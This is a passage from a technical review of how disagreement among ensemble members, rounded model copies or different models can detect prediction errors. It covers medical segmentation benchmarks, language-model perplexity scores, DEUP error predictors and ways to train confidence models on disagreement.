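Disagreement works much better in medical image segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour instead of naming a class. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* tested true deep ensembles of five networks on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid lesions. It measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area or volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If two outlines each enclose 100 pixels and share 80 of them, their Dice score is 0.8. The ensemble's confidence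 for a scan is the mean Dice score over the ten pairs of members.

The main learned alternative, quality regression, resembles a confidence model. A network with the same encoder design as the segmentation network takes a scan and its predicted outline and learns to predict the outline's Dice score against the expert's outline. Its training examples were out-of-fold predictions, so they had realistic errors.

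Pairwise Dice on the ensemble had the best AURC, closely followed by pairwise Dice on repeated dropout passes through one network. Quality regression often came third. It did well on three of the five 3D scan datasets but fell far behind on the prostate and Covid scans. The prostate dataset had only 26 training cases, and some test scans in both datasets came from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

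The risk in this AURC is one minus the Dice score against the expert's outline, averaged over the accepted scans. On the kidney and Covid scans, replacing the mean entropy of a single network with the ensemble's pairwise Dice lowered AURC by more than 0.1, so the Dice score of the accepted outlines, averaged over all thresholds, was more than 0.1 higher. Part of the gain came from the ensemble's better outlines, but measures that depend only on the ranking of the scans gave broadly the same order of methods.

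The benchmark was not a decisive test of learned confidence. The regression network was trained on outlines from single networks, and its training set was not balanced between good and bad outlines, though balancing it might have helped. For the ensemble itself, the benchmark included a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained to predict the Dice score from features such as the average confidence inside the outline and the number of separate regions. It usually did better than mean entropy but failed badly on the prostate scans, and pairwise Dice was still the most consistent score.

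Disagreement is also better suited to segmentation than to classification. Each member makes a decision about every pixel, so even two members can produce a detailed measure of overlap, whereas in classification they cast only two votes. Pairwise Dice resembles the measure of failure used in the main test, but the methods ranked in nearly the same order when the benchmark defined failure by the distance between outlines instead.

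Pairwise Dice did not detect errors that the members shared. In one kidney scan, the ensemble wrongly outlined masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney, and pairwise Dice did not flag the error because the members agreed. In a brain scan with an artificial brightness gradient, all the members seemed to rely too heavily on brightness, but they failed in different ways, so their disagreement revealed the error.

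### Language models and rounded copies

Models that differ more than the members of a deep ensemble do may share fewer mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model answer a question and a different model read the answer. Their score is the second model's perplexity, which is high when that model gives low probabilities to the words (or parts of words) in the answer. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer with two parts that have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4.

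On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, this score detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. It was better for 12 of 15 model pairs. The gains were largest on confident mistakes. OLMo-7B's own entropy detected its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90.

The advantage did not hold when Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions without a supporting text. Its own entropy had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the perplexity of Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, the quality of the score did not depend on how much more accurate the second model was, so Gorbett and Jana attribute it to differences between the models' designs. Members of a deep ensemble share a design and training data, so disagreement between them is probably less useful for predicting errors than these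 results suggest.

In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested the opposite extreme, two copies of the same trained network. One copy stores its weights in 8 bits and answers multiple-choice questions. The other receives the same questions, but its weights are rounded more coarsely. The copies share a random start and training run, so they are not a deep ensemble either.

For the smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, the best disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.684 on held-out questions, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit copy. The difference before rounding was about 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.011. Combining disagreement with the model's own confidence scores raised the AUROC by 0.009 over those scores alone. For the larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, neither disagreement nor the combination gave a clear improvement on the same test.

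More disagreement did not mean better error prediction. The coarsest copies, with 3-bit weights, answered almost at random and disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers. Those answers were more often right, so the AUROC of one disagreement measure fell to 0.41, worse than chance. Running the 8-bit copy again with the answer options in a different order predicted errors better than any of the rounded copies did, with an AUROC of 0.732.

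## Training a confidence model on disagreement

A confidence model could learn from labelled examples when disagreement signals an error, so disagreement need not serve as the failure score by itself. Corbière makes a similar suggestion in his thesis, which is to use the diversity of the ensemble members' predictions to refine the confidence target. He describes the idea in one sentence, with no formula or experiment.

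The confidence model could receive disagreement as an input, predict disagreement instead of errors, or train on examples that disagreement helped to select.

### Disagreement as an input

A confidence model that receives every member's probabilities has the information needed to compute how much they disagree, but a separate disagreement score can still help a simple model. Logistic regression, for example, only adds up weighted inputs, so it can't compute a variance from the probabilities. If the model receives only the averaged prediction or one member's features, the disagreement score adds new information.

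*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned error predictor that can take variance as an input. The predictor is trained on labelled examples from outside the classifier's training set, and its target is the trained classifier's loss on each example. With cross-entropy, that loss is the negative logarithm of TCP, so the target resembles ConfidNet's but puts more emphasis on confident mistakes. Lowering TCP from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69 to the loss, as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.5.

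Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of the expected loss that more data or a better model could remove. To do this, Lahlou and colleagues subtract from the expected loss the part that even a perfect model would have because the data are ambiguous. Failure prediction should skip this subtraction, because an error on an ambiguous image is still an error. The table shows why with two images and two classes.

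| | True probabilities | Classifier's probabilities | Chance of error | Expected loss | Unavoidable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Clearer digit | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 10% | 0.551 | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The classifier is five times as likely to be wrong on the smudged digit as on the clearer one, but the difference is larger for the clearer digit. The full expected loss ranks the two digits correctly.

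Lahlou and colleagues predict errors directly because the variance between ensemble members misses mistakes that all the members share. In regression with squared loss, the expected loss is the variance of the noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. Suppose the true mean is 5 and the noise has a variance of 1. If every member predicts 3, the expected loss is 1 + (3 − 5)² = 5, but the variance between members is 0. An error predictor can learn to recognise such mistakes if its training examples include similar ones.

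An error predictor whose only input is disagreement cannot distinguish one unanimous prediction from another, so it can only assign each of them the average loss of the group. Lahlou and colleagues therefore consider three other inputs: the image, an estimate of how common similar images are in the training data, and a marker for whether the image was in the training set.

They tested combinations of these inputs with ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. To obtain realistic errors, they trained networks on eight of the ten classes at a time and used images from the other two as unfamiliar examples. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss on SVHN's house numbers.

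| Inputs to the error predictor | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Density and marker | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Variance and marker | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Density, variance and marker | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| No error predictor, deep ensemble's own uncertainty | 0.381 | 0.401 |

Adding variance to the density and the marker raised the correlation by 0.023 for ResNet-18 and 0.044 for ResNet-50. Adding the image lowered it. But the variance came from a single network with an approximate Gaussian process, not from a deep ensemble. SVHN also contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so every prediction is wrong and the correlation only measures how confident those wrong predictions are. The results support using variance as an input for unfamiliar images, but don't show whether it helps find errors on ordinary ones.

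Lahlou and colleagues compared a learned error estimate with the disagreement of a three-network ensemble on the task of predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. The learned estimate had a correlation of 0.47 with the size of the errors, compared with 0.30 for disagreement. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the true values contained 36% with the learned estimate and 11% with the ensemble. The error predictor did not use disagreement as an input, so the experiment favours learning from errors over using disagreement but does not test the two together.

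In *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, Lee (2025) trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees to predict the errors of six ensembles, each with three members trained from different random seeds. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and the ensembles predicted a missing third entry. The confidence models' inputs included the ensemble's confidence, the frequency of each entry and three measures of disagreement, one of which was the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for the ensemble's answer.

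Lee then added two counts from training triples with the same relation, one of how often the first entry had appeared first and one of how often the predicted answer had been the answer. The counts improved AURC in all twelve comparisons, so disagreement had not captured all the available information about errors. In a separate comparison where the model also received the relation as an input, adding the counts lowered AURC by about 0.001 for the two best-trained ensembles and by about 0.04 for two others. The model used disagreement both with and without the counts, so these comparisons do not measure how much disagreement contributes. Khan and T measured this for rounded copies of a small language model and found that disagreement raised AUROC by only 0.009.

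### Lowering the target when members disagree

One way to implement Corbière's proposal is to subtract a penalty from the averaged TCP:

target = *t̄* − *λs*

Here *t̄* is the mean of the members' TCPs, *s* is their standard deviation, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The table shows three labelled images, with five members and *λ* = 0.5. On the third image, each member gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55.

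| Members' TCPs | Ensemble's answer | Averaged TCP | Standard deviation | Target with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | right | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | right | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | wrong | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The ensemble classifies the first two images correctly, and both have an averaged TCP of 0.60, so the penalty cannot help separate correct predictions from errors here. It makes the ranking worse by moving the second image below the third, which the ensemble misclassifies.

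The penalty could still help on new images if inputs on which the members disagree fail more often than their averaged TCP suggests. But with two classes, the target doesn't need to include it. A member that gives one class a probability of *p* gives the other 1 − *p*, so the standard deviation is the same whichever class is correct. The penalty therefore lowers the ideal output by exactly *λs*. One could instead subtract *λs* from the output of an ordinary confidence model and choose *λ* on held-out images without retraining.

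With more than two classes, the standard deviation of the TCPs can depend on the label. If two members give (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), the standard deviation is 0 when class one is correct and 0.25 otherwise. The ideal penalty is then an average over the possible labels. The variance summed over all classes avoids this problem because it can be computed without a label and subtracted after training.

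It is also unclear whether the penalty should lower confidence, because disagreement already lowers the ensemble's MCP and averaging often leaves an ensemble underconfident. Suppose the ensemble has an MCP of 0.7 on two sets of held-out images, one on which its members agree and one on which they disagree. If it is right on 70% of the first set and 80% of the second, disagreement should raise the score. One could check this by grouping held-out images by the confidence model's output and comparing the error rates of images with high and low disagreement within each group.

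Lee's results show how a fixed penalty can fail. An earlier version of the work proposed lowering confidence when an entry had never appeared in the same role with the same relation during training. For one type of model, this penalty detected errors with an AUROC of 0.69 on one graph. After further training with an improved procedure, the model was much more accurate, but the penalty's AUROC fell to 0.36, worse than chance. The counts behind the penalty were still useful when a confidence model could learn how to weight them. Disagreement may likewise be safer as an input than as a fixed penalty, because the confidence model can learn whether disagreement should raise or lower the score.

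A penalty also has almost no effect on the ensemble's own training images. If the averaged TCP is *t̄*, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(*t̄*(1 − *t̄*)), which is about 0.032 when *t̄* is 0.999. With *λ* = 0.5, the penalty is at most 0.016. Using disagreement as an input causes a related problem, because a confidence model trained on these images is trained with almost none of the disagreement it will encounter in use.

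Held-out images solve this problem only if no member has trained on them. When four members have trained on an image and the fifth has not, as in the earlier example with TCPs of 0.99 and 0.4, most of the disagreement may come from that difference in training.

### The share of members that are right

Another target is the fraction of members that choose the correct class, which is 0.6 if three of five do. A member counts the same whether it gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. When members are very overconfident, this target nearly equals the averaged TCP.

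This target varies more than a right-or-wrong label. If the ensemble is right but two of its five members are wrong, the target is 0.6 instead of 1, so the confidence model can learn from near misses. At the accuracies that Rahaman and Thiery measured on CIFAR-100, the target would average 0.71 on test images, compared with 0.78 for right-or-wrong labels.

The ideal output, however, has the same flaw as the ideal output for averaged TCP. If *vₖ* is the share of members that choose class *k*, and *qₖ* is the probability that this class is correct, the ideal output is

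*q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *q_K v_K*

Suppose the members split three to two between two classes on one group of images, and the majority is right on 95% of them. The ideal output is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.59. If the members are unanimous on a second group but right on only 70% of it, the ideal output is 0.70, so the riskier group gets the higher score. A right-or-wrong target would instead give 0.95 for the first group and 0.70 for the second.

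### Predicting disagreement from one model

Training a model to predict disagreement is useful when a single member or a student model replaces the ensemble to save computation. A student that predicts only the ensemble's average gives no measure of how much the members disagreed, but a second output could estimate this. Such a predictor has little benefit while the full ensemble is running, because disagreement can be computed directly from the members' outputs.

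A model that predicts ensemble disagreement needs no labels, because its training target is the disagreement among the members' outputs, which can be computed for any images. It can therefore train on images that the ensemble was not trained on. Lahlou and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues that trains a separate network to predict an ensemble's variance, but object that it learns only from the ensemble's training data. Adding new unlabelled images would avoid this limitation.

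In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's features can predict its disagreement with others. They used large pretrained image models, including CLIP, which was trained on images with text, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. For each image, they found the 50 ImageNet training images with the most similar features in each model. Two models' agreement on an image is the fraction of these neighbours they share. If CLIP and DINOv2 share 20 of their 50 neighbours, their agreement is 0.4.

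A small network then received one model's features and predicted that model's average agreement with several others. For six starting models, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.77, so the predictions explained roughly half of the variance. In a test with three of the models, a plain two-layer network reached correlations of only 0.49 to 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the residual network used in the main experiments.

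In these tests, the model that supplied the features also helped determine the target. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's features to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation fell to 0.58, which means the predictions explained about a third of the variance. Without retraining, the correlation was also lower on unfamiliar data, ranging from 0.41 to 0.66 on nine other datasets and falling to 0.39 on ImageNet images with severe noise.

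To relate disagreement to classification performance, Ma and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features for each of the nine datasets. They then measured the rank correlation between disagreement and the classifier's Brier score on each image. The average Kendall correlation was 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.21 means that predicted disagreement ranked about 60% of image pairs in the same order as their Brier scores, compared with 50% by chance.

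They suggest that predicted disagreement may do better than measured disagreement because training filters out noise. The predictor also uses the same CLIP features as the classifier, so it may partly learn which images those features represent poorly. Either way, the correlation with performance is weak. It is also not a direct measure of failure prediction, because the Brier score penalises correct answers given with low confidence as well as wrong ones.

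These models differ in design, training data and training method. Members of a deep ensemble differ only through randomness in training, so their disagreement may be harder to predict from one member's features. Testing this would require a new experiment, with the classifier's MCP as a baseline to show whether predicted disagreement adds any information.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

Disagreement can also help find likely errors on unlabelled images. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) evaluates an existing classifier by comparing its predictions with those of a separate ensemble of check models. The check models should agree with the classifier where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. They can disagree either by predicting the correct class or by scattering their votes over several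 classes.

The method runs in rounds:

1. Train the check models on the labelled training images.
2. Mark an unlabelled test image as a suspected error if the check models' majority vote differs from the classifier's answer.
3. Give each suspected error the majority vote as a provisional label.
4. Train the check models again on the original images and the suspected errors, with a lower weight on the provisional labels, and return to step 2.

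The provisional labels can be wrong, as long as they differ from the classifier's answer. Retraining makes the check models disagree with the classifier more consistently on suspected errors. Chen and colleagues report that retraining also helps find further errors, because correct provisional labels improve the check models and because the models' votes on the other images remain varied.

The experiments used two kinds of check ensemble. One consists of five networks trained from different random starts, like a deep ensemble. The other consists of five snapshots from a single training run that also makes the features of test images resemble those of training images. The experiments covered 59 pairs of training and test sets, and in most pairs the test data differed from the training data. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for detecting a standard network's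 errors. Proxy Risk is an earlier method that trains one check model to disagree with the classifier as much as possible.

| Test data | MCP | Proxy Risk | Random starts | Snapshots with matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.467 | 0.844 | 0.698 | 0.881 |
| Office objects | 0.281 | 0.605 | 0.715 | 0.767 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.850 | 0.654 | 0.872 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
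| Amazon reviews | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

The ensemble with random starts beat MCP on four of the five groups but beat Proxy Risk on only two. The snapshots did best on all five, although their lead on the Amazon reviews was negligible. Adapting to the test images therefore seems to matter more than using separate random starts. F1 depends on the threshold each method uses to separate errors from correct answers, so it does not show which method ranks predictions best.

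Chen and colleagues prove that the method works under certain conditions, but the guarantee can be loose. When they trained on handwritten digits and tested on an altered version, check models disagreed with the classifier on at most 3.4% of its correct answers, on average. At the level of diversity they measured, the theorem requires marking an image even if only about 10.5% of check models disagree. In the worst case, the disagreements are concentrated on images that just reach this threshold, and the method marks up to 3.4/10.5, or 32%, of the correct answers.

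Using this method to check a deep ensemble would require a second set of networks, since the ensemble's own majority vote rarely differs from its averaged prediction. Predictions on which the second set disagrees with the ensemble could then serve as examples of suspected errors for training the confidence model. But without true labels, the confidence model would learn to flag the same predictions as the second set and miss the same errors.

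A safer use of disagreement is to choose which images people should label. Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 5% of 20,000 unlabelled images. Labelling 1,000 at random would reveal about 50 errors. If the ensemble is wrong on 25% of the 1,000 images its members disagree on most, labelling those instead would reveal 250.

Selecting training images by disagreement preserves the confidence model's ideal output, whereas giving errors more weight distorts it. Disagreement depends on the image and not on its label, so the selected images include both right and wrong answers, and the share of right answers stays the same among images that look alike to the members. The training set still needs some images on which the members agree, because otherwise it would contain no mistakes that they all share. The images used to test the confidence model or set a threshold should be a random sample, since the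 error rate among the selected images is much higher than in normal use.
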